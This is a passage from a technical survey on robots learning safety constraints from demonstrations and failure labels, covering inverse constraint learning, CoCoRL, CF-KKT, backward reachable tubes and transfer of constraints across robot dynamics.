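They also tried the method on a real quadcopter. A researcher labelled 100 simulated flights in a model of the room and flagged 52 for problems such as passing too close to a table or flying through a ladder. The target was a 5% failure rate, which required a miss rate of 9.6%. In 30 real flights over six routes, the drone flew higher above the table and did not fly through the ladder. It occasionally entered the warning region, which it had not done in simulation, probably because the real drone moved slightly differently from the simulated one. Thirty flights are too few to confirm the target, because even zero failures would only show that the failure rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

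### New kinds of failure and different judges

The guarantee assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones. To test this, Feldman and colleagues changed how often the simulated drone started on each side of the room, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. When a quarter of the training flights started on the less common side, the miss rate stayed near the permitted 5% whatever the mix of starting sides in later flights. When no training flights started there, the miss rate rose sharply as crashes on that side became more frequent.

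They also bound the damage. If $d$ is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event, the permitted miss rate rises by at most

$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d - d^2).$$

If 10% of failures shift from one kind to another, $d$ is at most 0.1. With 25 examples, a 5% miss rate could then rise to about 23%. This is a worst case, but the experiment suggests the real increase is small as long as the examples include every kind of failure.

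People also differ in what they consider safe. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a separate region for each person and checking how many of the other person's error states it contains. If both regions pass this check, the designer can pool the data. If not, the robot can raise an alarm in either region, which satisfies both people but produces more false alarms.

The method assumes that the unsafe region does not move. In the real flights, the warning region was tied to positions in one room, so if the table were moved, the drone would still get warnings at the table's old position but not at its new one. Feldman and colleagues propose describing obstacles relative to the drone instead, so that it could learn that flying under any table is unsafe.

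## Inferring shared constraints from demonstrations of several tasks

The stop-button method needs a person to mark some runs as unsafe, but often the only records show people doing things properly. Someone who watches a cook make toast sees no broken plates and hears no rule against breaking them, yet a kitchen robot must follow that rule in every task. Constraint inference tries to work out such hidden rules from the behaviour of people who follow them. The usual clue is that a person passes up an option that would have served their goal better. For example, if a driver in a hurry goes around a field, something probably forbids driving across it.

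A driver may stay out of a field because it is mined or simply because it isn't on the way, and safe demonstrations look the same in either case. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same path equally well. A constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do fits the demonstrations perfectly but is useless for almost any other task. In a continuous space, a constraint has to classify infinitely many points as allowed or forbidden, and the demonstrations pass through very few of them.

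### Forbidding more always improves the fit

Many methods assume that an expert chooses among the permitted routes at random, but favours those with a high total reward $R$:

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{route})}}{\sum_{\text{permitted routes}} e^{R}}.$$

The best constraint is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose three routes lead to a goal, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the expert always takes the route with reward 1.

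| Forbidden routes | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The route worth 2 | 73% |
| The routes worth 2 and 0 | 100% |

Forbidding the best route greatly improves the fit to the expert's choice. Forbidding the worst route also improves the fit, although the expert had little reason to take it. A common remedy is to add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. The gains here are 1.09 and 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, so a threshold of 0.5 forbids only the best route and a threshold of 0.1 forbids both. The data do not determine which threshold is right.

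Recent methods still forbid some safe states. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) stud­ies a small grid where some experts prefer to walk on grass and others on rocks, but all must avoid water. The algorithm receives 20 unlabelled demonstrations, groups them by preference and looks for a constraint that all the experts share. Over 50 repetitions, it found about 96% of the water cells. On average, 13% of the cells it forbade were safe, and it typically forbade these because no expert had visited them.

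### A penalty can fail where a constraint works

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a reward function from demonstrations. It could explain the driver's detour with a penalty for crossing the field, but a penalty tuned to one task may be too small for another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path earns 10 and a detour earns 9. A penalty of 1.5 on the shortest path would explain why the expert always takes the detour, since it lowers the shortest path's reward to $10 - 1.5 = 8.5$. In a new task where the detour earns only 8, an agent with this penalty takes the forbidden path, whereas a constraint would rule that path out in both tasks.

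Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that, for limits on expected totals, there may be no penalty that works for every task. For example, in the left-right problem from the introduction, each move left gives a reward of 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and the best policy within the damage limit randomises. An agent will randomise only if the penalty per unit of damage is exactly 1. If another task gives a reward of 2 for each move left, the penalty has to be exactly 2. Even at the right value, going left once and going left forever score the same after the penalty, so the penalty does not keep the agent within the limit.

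### A game between a constraint chooser and a learner

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat constraint inference as a game. They assume that the reward of each task is known and that the true constraint belongs to a known class of candidates, such as all linear functions of a robot's position. Write $J_r(\pi)$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and cost over an episode of $T$ steps, and $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy. For a single task, each round has two steps:

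1. The learner finds the policy with the highest reward whose cost, under the current constraint, is no higher than the expert's.
2. The chooser picks the candidate constraint that best separates the learner's policies so far from the expert's, by making $\sum_i \big(J_c(\pi_i) - J_c(\pi_E)\big)$ as large as possible.

Suppose the expert walks around a wet patch of floor. With no constraint, the first learner walks straight through it. The expert never does, so the chooser forbids the patch, and the next learner looks for another shortcut. In practice, the chooser also limits how much the constraint changes between rounds, which keeps the game from cycling.

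Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints from this process leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert and satisfies

$$J_{c^*}(\pi) \le J_{c^*}(\pi_E) + \bar\epsilon\, T,$$

where $c^*$ is the true constraint and $\bar\epsilon$ is the chooser's average regret per step, which approaches zero as the rounds go on. The reward part follows because step 1 always allows the expert's own policy. The cost part follows because the chooser does almost as well as if it had used the best single candidate throughout, and the true constraint is one of the candidates. If the learners were much less safe than the expert, the chooser could have exploited the difference.

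The theorem guarantees only that the learner will be about as safe as the expert, so if the expert occasionally breaks a plate, the robot may too. It doesn't require the learned constraint to equal the true one, or the expert to be optimal.

### Several tasks rule out over-strict constraints

The single-task guarantee does not hold for other tasks. Many learning algorithms keep their policies slightly random, so the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach. The chooser then gains by forbidding every state the expert did not visit.

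In the multi-task game, each task has its own learner, but a single constraint applies to all the tasks. The chooser may use only constraints that every expert satisfies. For example, an expert making toast may never go near the sink, so the toast demonstrations alone are compatible with a constraint against approaching it. Adding demonstrations of washing dishes at the sink eliminates that constraint. The chooser can still forbid parts of the kitchen that no expert visits.

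Pooling the demonstrations before learning the constraint is important. If ten experts each use a different tenth of a room, a constraint learned from one of them could forbid the other 90%. Nine of the ten separate constraints would then forbid any given spot, so averaging them, or taking the strictest at each spot, would close the whole room. With pooled data, the whole room stays open because at least one expert went to each spot.

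### How many tasks are enough?

Kim and colleagues first give a condition under which the demonstrations identify the true constraint completely. In a finite problem, an occupancy measure describes each policy by $|S||A|$ numbers, and a limit on expected cost is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. Two points determine a line, and three determine a plane. Similarly, their theorem requires $|S||A|$ optimal experts whose policies lie exactly on the boundary, none of them a mixture of the others. This excludes any expert whose task never brings it up to the limit. A seven-by-seven grid with four actions would need 196 experts.

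They consider this too much to ask, because a robot does not need to know the constraint in places where no task gives it a reason to go. Their second condition instead assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the experts meet the limit on average and that every candidate constraint allows at least one policy. If $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error per step, the number of tasks needed is of order

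$$\frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's average cost on new tasks then exceeds the experts' by at most $3\varepsilon$ per step plus the chooser's regret, and its average reward falls short by at most $2\varepsilon$ per step. For 1,000 candidates, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 8,500 tasks. The $3\varepsilon$ term would then allow an extra cost of 0.15 per step, where a step's cost lies between −1 and 1. The bound applies to the average over tasks, so the learner could still be very unsafe in a rare one.

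### A walking robot and a maze

The first experiments used a simulated four-legged robot with one task and one hidden limit on either its speed or its position. The candidate constraints were linear functions of the restricted quantity. Kim and colleagues compared the results with their adaptation of a 2020 method by Chou and colleagues, which estimates the constraint once instead of in rounds. All figures are averages over three runs.

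| Hidden limit | Method | Error in the learned limit | Reward relative to expert | Cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Earlier method | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Earlier method | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

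After ten rounds the game had recovered both limits almost exactly. The policy for the speed limit still had a slightly higher cost than the expert's. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the learned limits were less accurate, but the learner earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

These recoveries depended on considering only a narrow class of constraints. If the constraint can only be a linear boundary on position, a few good demonstrations can determine it. The second experiment allowed a much wider class by representing the constraint with a neural network. The robot had to cross a maze to one of ten goals, and it could walk through the walls at a cost of 1 per step. When trained on one task's demonstrations, the network learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When trained on demonstrations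 of all ten, it approximately recovered the maze, and the learners matched the experts' rewards and violations.

However, the learner had demonstrations for all ten goals, and the reported results are for those same goals. The maze experiment therefore supports the argument about over-strict constraints but doesn't test the theorem about unseen tasks.

### Certifying mixtures of safe behaviour

Drivers on the same road have different destinations and preferences, which an observer rarely knows. An observer who doesn't know a driver's reward can't tell which opportunities the driver passed up. Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, avoids this problem by inferring only what must be safe given that every demonstration was safe.

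CoCoRL describes each policy by the expected discounted totals of a few features, and assumes that every cost is a linear function of them. Suppose we scale two features to lie between 0 and 1: the share of time a car spends above a certain speed, and the share it spends close to another car. Two safe drivers have averages of $(0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.2)$. A car that follows each driver's policy in half of its journeys has averages of $(0.4, 0.4)$. For any linear limit $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 \le u$, its cost is

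$$\tfrac12(0.2w_1 + 0.6w_2) + \tfrac12(0.6w_1+0.2w_2) \le \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 u = u,$$

so it is safe whatever the weights are, and however many limits there are.

The point $(0.6, 0.6)$ remains undecided. The demonstrations fit both a limit of 0.8 on the sum of the two features, which would forbid it, and a limit of 0.6 on each feature, which would allow it. Even $(0.2, 0.2)$ is undecided, although it looks more cautious than either driver. CoCoRL does not assume that less of a feature is always safer, and the demonstrations also fit a rule that the two features must add up to at least 0.8, which would forbid this point.

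With more demonstrations, the certified region is their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. CoCoRL describes this region with linear inequalities, uses them as the limits of an ordinary CMDP, and solves it for whatever reward the user wants. Any policy in the hull is safe if the demonstrators were safe, even if they drove poorly. No method can certify more from the same information, because for every policy outside the hull, there are rewards and limits that would make all the demonstrators optimal and that policy unsafe.

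A policy in the hull only has to match some mixture of the demonstrators' feature averages, which it can do without copying any of them. The features must therefore include everything that the true limits depend on. If they leave out pedestrians, for example, a car can match the averages of careful drivers and still hit a pedestrian.

### The number of demonstrations

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best policy. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many demonstrations make this unlikely, assuming that rewards are linear in the features, that the demonstrators are optimal and that new rewards come from the same distribution as theirs. Each optimal demonstrator can then be taken to occupy a corner of the true safe region. If the region has at most $v$ corners, the best policy for a new task is in the hull with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

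$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/v)}{\log(1-\delta/v)}$$

demonstrations. For 95% probability, this is about 1,060 demonstrations for 10 corners and 15,200 for 100. The number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. With ten limits, it is of order 100 for four features and 100,000 for ten.

If the demonstrators are only approximately optimal, the bound is far larger. For two features, 10 corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it is about 2.6 billion demonstrations. The bound is clearly very loose, because it grows as the demonstrators become more rational, even though their behaviour should then be more informative.

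The observer must also estimate each demonstrator's averages from a finite number of runs. For ten features, three limits and 200 demonstrators, the theorem requires about 1,900 runs from each demonstrator to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no limit is exceeded by more than 0.5 on a total that can reach 10. Using a confidence region around each estimate can remove this excess, but it makes the certified region smaller and harder to compute.

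### CoCoRL in grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids with 20 goal cells and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and with more demonstrations their reward approached the best that a safe policy could achieve. Versions of inverse reinforcement learning, including one that knew the demonstrators' rewards, violated the limits.

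In a driving simulator where the car had to cross a four-way intersection, CoCoRL was again safe throughout but needed around 200 demonstrations to reach a high reward. When the certified region was small, the optimiser occasionally failed to find any policy in it, and the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. The cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but violated speed limits and the required distance to other vehicles whenever these conflicted with the reward.

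Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures can only repeat what the experts did, and so may perform very badly on a new task. This is correct if the reward is linear in the features that define the hull, because a linear function always reaches its maximum over a hull at a corner, and each corner is a demonstration. In one driving test, however, CoCoRL learned from left and right turns and then drove straight on, safely and with a good reward, whereas choosing the best demonstrated policy did much worse. Presumably the new reward depended on something the hull did not restrict, such as the destination.

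### Imagined shortcuts in place of unsafe examples

Kim and colleagues' learner has to practise under constraints that are still wrong, which requires a simulator or a tolerance for accidents. Other methods learn from a fixed set of records, but those records usually include unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) replaces the unsafe examples with imagined ones. Its method, CF-KKT, assumes that the reward is known and differentiable, and that the demonstrator obeys the constraint at every step and gets as much reward as the constraint allows. Because the dynamics are unknown, CF-KKT fits a neural network to the movements in the demonstrations.

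It then looks for shortcuts that the expert did not take:

1. Pick a stretch of 24 steps from a demonstration.
2. Change the actions at random and use the learned dynamics to predict where they would lead.
3. Compare the predicted reward with that of the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
4. Keep the variation, called a counterfactual, if its reward is higher, and train a second network to classify it as forbidden.

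The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert earns 20 from some point onward and a variation would earn 22. If every step of the variation were safe, the expert could have followed it, continued safely and earned 22, so the expert would not have been optimal. The variation must therefore break the constraint somewhere.

The proof requires a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and an exact value for the steps that follow. In practice, the dynamics and the value are learned estimates. Zhang, Chou and Chiu checked the selected variations against the true constraints on five simulated robots, and between 92% and 100% of the variations contained a violation. But the proof does not identify which step contains the violation, and CF-KKT trains on the average over the whole stretch. On one robot, a quarter of the states in the selected variations were safe.

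CF-KKT also learns from the expert's own path, using a version of the balance equation from the section on EPO. If a small change to that path would increase the reward and the expert doesn't make it, the constraint must exactly offset that gain. The full equation links every step to the next, which made training unstable, so the method applies a simplified version to one step at a time.

A second theorem covers the easier case where the form of the constraint is known and only one number in it is unknown. Under some regularity conditions, if the error in the learned dynamics is small, the error in that number is at most proportional to it. From one demonstration per robot, the method estimated a swimmer's obstacle radius as 0.22 instead of 0.20 and a running robot's position limit as −2.98 instead of −3. For a four-legged robot, it estimated the limit as −2.05 instead of −3, which would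 wrongly rule out a safe strip almost one unit wide. There is no comparable theorem for constraints represented by a neural network.

### Fewer violations, but not none

In four two-dimensional mazes, Zhang, Chou and Chiu measured the overlap between the true and inferred unsafe regions as the area in both divided by the area in either. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received unsafe examples. For this comparison, the 15% of the map that each method rated most suspicious counted as unsafe, so the score reflects how well a method ranks locations but not whether it forbids the right amount of the map.

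The main experiments used five simulated walking and running robots. The table gives the number of steps per 1,000-step episode that broke the hidden limit, averaged over ten seeds.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopping, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Running, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
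| Walking, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT reduced violations on every robot and earned more reward on two of them. But a walking robot that exceeds its speed limit in 7% of its steps is still not safe. CF-KKT learns the constraint without unsafe data, but these experiments trained the final policies on a dataset with unsafe behaviour, after removing the steps that the learned constraint classified as forbidden.

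Knowing the reward also matters. When a network trained only to predict the reward replaced the known one, violations on the running robot rose from 54 to 134. Training the network to also match the slope of the true reward reduced violations to 51, but that requires knowing the true reward.

### Permitting too much and permitting too little

Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested versions of CF-KKT with parts removed and found that the two sources of evidence err in opposite directions. For each version, they compared the share of steps in a mixed dataset that it would permit with the share that was safe.

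| Robot and hidden limit | Actually safe | Counterfactuals only | Expert's path only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Four-legged, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopping, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Running, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walking, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

When the network was trained only on counterfactuals, it had no examples of permitted behaviour and forbade everything. Three of the robots then had few or no violations, mainly because they made no useful progress. When it was trained only on the expert's path, it permitted too much on four of the five robots. The full method permitted a smaller share of steps than the true constraint on all five, yet its policies still broke the limits. An inferred constraint can evidently be too strict in some places and too lax in others, so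 the share of permitted steps is a poor measure of safety.

Kim and colleagues' method and CoCoRL handle missing evidence differently. The multi-task game forbids a behavior mainly because a learner gained by it and the experts did not do it. A hazard in a corner where no training task offers a reward may therefore stay permitted, and a new task with its goal in that corner would send the robot into the hazard. CoCoRL excludes the corner until a demonstration justifies including it, but it also excludes safe shortcuts that no demonstrator took. Its errors usually reduce reward rather than safety, provided that the fallback is harmless. Standing still, for example, is harmless before an intersection but not in the middle of one.

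A wrong belief about what the expert wants can also make a constraint too strict. A method that assumes drivers want the shortest route will infer from a scenic detour that the direct road is closed. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, adapt the multi-task game to train a safety filter, which corrects a controller's actions only when they would lead to danger. They note that if the expert departs from the assumed controller for reasons other than safety, the filter learns to forbid safe states. CoCoRL avoids this problem because it does not use the expert's reward.

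Some methods let the designer choose between the two errors. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) score each action by both its expected reward and its apparent safety, to balance caution against rewarding but possibly unsafe steps. Liu and colleagues' method takes a confidence level and returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. If the resulting policy performs too poorly, the designer knows to collect more demonstrations.

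Choosing those demonstrations well also helps. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses new demonstrations by how much they would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. For the driver, the most useful request would be a journey to a place directly behind the second field. A driver in a hurry will either cross the field, which proves that crossing is allowed, or take the long way round, which suggests that it is not.

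## Whether an inferred constraint holds for a robot with different dynamics

The situations a careful driver avoids depend on the car as well as the road. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $b$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2b)$. At 10 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m. Careful drivers of the first car therefore never get within 10 m of a wall while heading towards it at 10 m/s, and constraint inference could infer a rule from this behaviour. If the second car follows that rule but starts braking only 10 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

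Qadri, Swamy and colleagues argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) that an inferred constraint can depend on the dynamics even when the true constraint does not. By contrast, researchers have often expected constraints to carry over from one robot to another. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a speed limit, which applies to every vehicle. Its experiments applied a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot to a simple point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Liu and colleagues say constraints have an advantage over penalties because a forbidden state stays forbidden whatever the dynamics.

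### The failure set and the backward reachable tube

The failure set contains the states that are themselves unsafe, such as those where a car is touching the wall. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid failure, including the failure set itself. For the cars, a state is a distance from the wall and a speed $v$ towards it, and the tube consists of all states where the distance is less than $v^2/(2b)$. Both cars have the same failure set, but at any given speed the second car's tube extends twice as far from the wall.

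If wind or another disturbance also acts on the system, the tube contains every state from which no policy can avoid failure under the worst disturbance. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute the tube, gives each state a value equal to the smallest clearance from failure that the system will ever have under the best controls and the worst disturbance. States with a negative value form the tube. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, the first car has a value of 2 m and the second −8 m.

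### Why demonstrations point to the tube

Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who maximises reward while avoiding the failure set has the same best policies as one who maximises the same reward while avoiding the whole tube. An expert who never fails cannot have entered the tube, because failure would then have been inevitable. An expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside it. We therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid, and the same argument applies to any set in between.

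A second theorem explains why inference would pick the tube from among these sets. It concerns Kim and colleagues' game between a learner and a constraint chooser. In the first round there is no constraint, and the learner acts randomly enough to visit every state. The chooser then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. With unlimited data, the best classifier gives each state the score

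$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits state $s$. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert goes everywhere except the tube, the forbidden set is exactly the tube.

The theorem assumes an expert who values randomness as well as reward, and therefore visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. Real drivers keep to a few routes, so the classifier will also forbid states outside the tube. The theorem also assumes that both players solve their problems exactly and that the constraint can be any function of the state. If the designer allows only limits on position, for example, the classifier cannot represent a tube that depends on speed.

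Disturbances such as wind weaken the argument further, because the proof assumes that failure is certain from anywhere inside the tube. Failure is certain there only under the worst wind, so an expert in milder weather could enter the tube and leave it unharmed.

### Two simulated cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both cars move forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and the less agile car by up to 0.7, with the same limits on their turning rates. Wind can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car can reverse away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than the wind can push it forward, while the less agile car can reverse at only 0.1. As a result, the agile car's tube is close to the obstacle itself, and the less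 agile car's tube is larger.

For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained an expert that knew the obstacle's location and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They then used Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm to infer a constraint from each set, with a small neural network whose output ranged from −1 to 1. They counted states with an output above 0.6 as unsafe. For comparison, they computed the true tubes on a grid with 200 points for each of the two position coordinates and the heading, or eight million points in total.

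The learned sets looked similar to the computed tubes, but the evidence for this is mostly visual. The paper reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores, averaged over three runs, but only in a bar chart whose caption describes a comparison with the failure set. If the caption is right, the scores do not show how well the learned sets match the tubes. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to limited coverage by the experts. More coverage would have taken a lot more computation, because the algorithm has to train a policy for every task.

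The agile car suggests why earlier experiments did not reveal the problem. Robots that can stop or turn almost instantly are common in this literature, and their tubes are barely larger than their failure sets. The test can also hide the difference. Zhang, Chou and Chiu evaluated the learned constraint at zero velocity when they measured how well CF-KKT recovered the obstacles in four mazes. A stationary robot just outside an obstacle can stay there, so the tube and the failure set coincide at zero velocity. The overlap scores therefore cannot show whether the forbidden region grows with speed.

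### Computing tubes from data

Qadri and colleagues see a use for this result, because inference can be used to estimate a tube from safe demonstrations when the failure set is unknown. Many safe-control methods need a tube, and computing one on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Knowing the tube can also speed up training, since the learner has fewer policies to consider.

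They compare the tube to a value function and the failure set to a reward function. A value function makes it easier to find a good policy, but it depends on the robot's dynamics. A reward function can describe the same task for many robots.

### When a borrowed rule is unsafe and when it is only cautious

The effect of transferring a rule to a new robot depends on how that robot uses it. The table shows what happens to each of the two cars at 10 m/s if it uses the rule learned from the other car's drivers.

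| Braking of the demonstrators' car | Braking of the new car | New car plans ahead | New car reacts only at the rule's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | Brakes at 20 m and stops in time | Brakes at 10 m and hits the wall at 7 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | Starts slowing at 20 m, though 10 m would be enough | Brakes fully at 20 m and stops 10 m short |

The last column describes a simple safety filter. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that such filters rely on an invariant set, a set of states that the system can stay inside forever. The states that the first car's rule permits are invariant for that car but not for the second. A predictive safety filter reduces this problem by planning several steps ahead, but it needs a model of the second car's brakes.

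Qadri and colleagues analyse robots that optimise a new policy under a constraint inferred from another robot, which corresponds to planning ahead. They show that a constraint from a clumsy robot makes an agile one overcautious. They conclude the same about a constraint passed from a moderately agile robot to a clumsy one, but this does not follow from their definitions. By definition, a clumsy robot outside its own tube can stay outside it forever. The moderately agile robot's tube lies inside the clumsy robot's tube, so avoiding the inner tube requires no extra caution, as the first row of the table illustrates.

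A planner that ignores a robot's dynamics can lead it into the failure set even when that set is known exactly. In the mazes, Zhang, Chou and Chiu planned routes across the cells of a map and had a separate controller steer a robot with momentum along them. Even with the true obstacle map, the robot cut corners in three of the four mazes and spent between 1.8% and 6% of its steps in forbidden areas. *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) also found that a mismatch between training and deployment environments can lead to unsafe movements, and proposed a more robust form of inference.

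*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) guarantees that, if the permitted cost is zero, the inferred constraint prevents any action that would violate the constraints in both the old and the new environment. This guarantee does not cover actions that are dangerous only in the new environment. For example, at 20 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the first car can safely continue for a moment, but the second must brake.

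They also bound the loss of optimality when the true constraint is the same in both environments. The bound grows with the difference between the environments' transition probabilities. In four gridworlds, they raised the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The inferred constraints still produced safe policies, whereas inferred penalties did not. But an agent on a grid has no momentum, so this was a mild test of changed dynamics.

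### Learning from robots with different dynamics

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by collecting demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, but they have not tested this. For the two cars at 10 m/s, the overlap of the 10 m and 20 m zones is the 10 m zone, so including the car with weaker brakes doesn't shrink it. Shrinking the zone to 1 m would require a demonstrator that brakes at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity.

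Demonstrators with different strengths would be more useful. A car that turns sharply can avoid some obstacles that a car with good brakes would hit, and vice versa. The overlap equals the failure set only if each state outside that set is one from which at least one demonstrator can escape. A single constraint that wrongly permits a state is enough to remove it from the overlap. If ten constraints each wrongly permit 2% of the failure set, and their errors are independent, the overlap omits about 18% of the failure set.

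There is more evidence that varied dynamics help with inferring rewards than with inferring constraints. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a reward learned from at least two experts can transfer to any dynamics if the experts' dynamics differ enough. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of demonstrations this takes. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then selects dynamics to reduce the remaining uncertainty. For constraints, Yue and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work.

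Qadri and colleagues also suggest defining the constraint on features that do not depend on the dynamics. For instance, a rule about position alone would have to permit the space beside the wall once one driver had parked there. The rule could then forbid the wall itself, with braking distance worked out separately for each car.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what it infers from demonstrations into a reward for the task and a remainder that serves as the constraint. A robot can then reuse the constraint with objects whose dynamic properties differ from those of the object in the demonstrations. The tests covered tray carrying, wiping and wall following in a total of 6,000 simulated environments.

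### Inferring an obstacle from a safety filter

If an observer knows how a robot's safety filter works, it can calculate which obstacle caused the robot to change course. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, use this to let robots in a team learn about obstacles that only one of them knows. For an obstacle with centre $\theta$ and radius $r$, they define $h(s) = \|s-\theta\|^2 - r^2$, which is positive outside the obstacle. The filter makes the smallest change to the planned action that satisfies

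$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the largest share of $h$ that the robot may use up in one step.

Suppose that $r = 1$ m and $\gamma = 0.5$, and that a robot 7 m from the obstacle's centre plans to move 3 m straight towards it. At the start, $h = 49 - 1 = 48$, so after the step it must be at least 24, which means a distance of at least 5 m. The filter therefore shortens the step to 2 m. A teammate that knows the plan and the filter can work backwards. The direction of the change shows that the obstacle is straight ahead, and its distance $x$ from the robot's new position satisfies

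$$x^2 - 1 = 0.5\,\big((x+2)^2 - 1\big).$$

The solutions are 5 and −1, and only 5 puts the obstacle ahead of the robot. The teammate has located the obstacle itself, so a robot with different brakes could use that position to calculate its own tube.

One observation is enough to infer a constraint of this form, provided that the filter was active and the robot can accelerate in every relevant direction. If the robots must also keep a formation, there is one more unknown than there are equations, so Nguyen and colleagues use an iterative solver that starts from the simpler solution. They prove that the solver converges, but not that it converges to the true obstacle.

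In 100 simulated runs, each with two robots and two or three obstacles, the method found 90% of the obstacles, with an average position error of 0.001 and an average of 0.1 collisions. When the filter acted only at an obstacle's edge instead of gradually, the method found 19% and the average number of collisions rose to 5.6, mainly because the teammate had already hit the obstacle before the first robot reacted. Gradual caution therefore helped both robots. In hardware tests, two four-legged robots joined by a rope got around an obstacle and through a gap between walls, although only the rear robot knew about them in advance.

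The calculation is sensitive to the assumed level of caution. If the teammate in the example assumed $\gamma = 0.25$, it would place the obstacle 13 m ahead instead of 5 m. An observer of human drivers would know neither their $\gamma$ nor what they would have done without the obstacle.

CF-KKT's version for constraints of a known form also accounts for the dynamics explicitly, but learns them from the demonstrations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu did not test the inferred limits on a robot with different dynamics, and the robots in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments all used the same motion model.

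## Robots that infer safety rules from what they see

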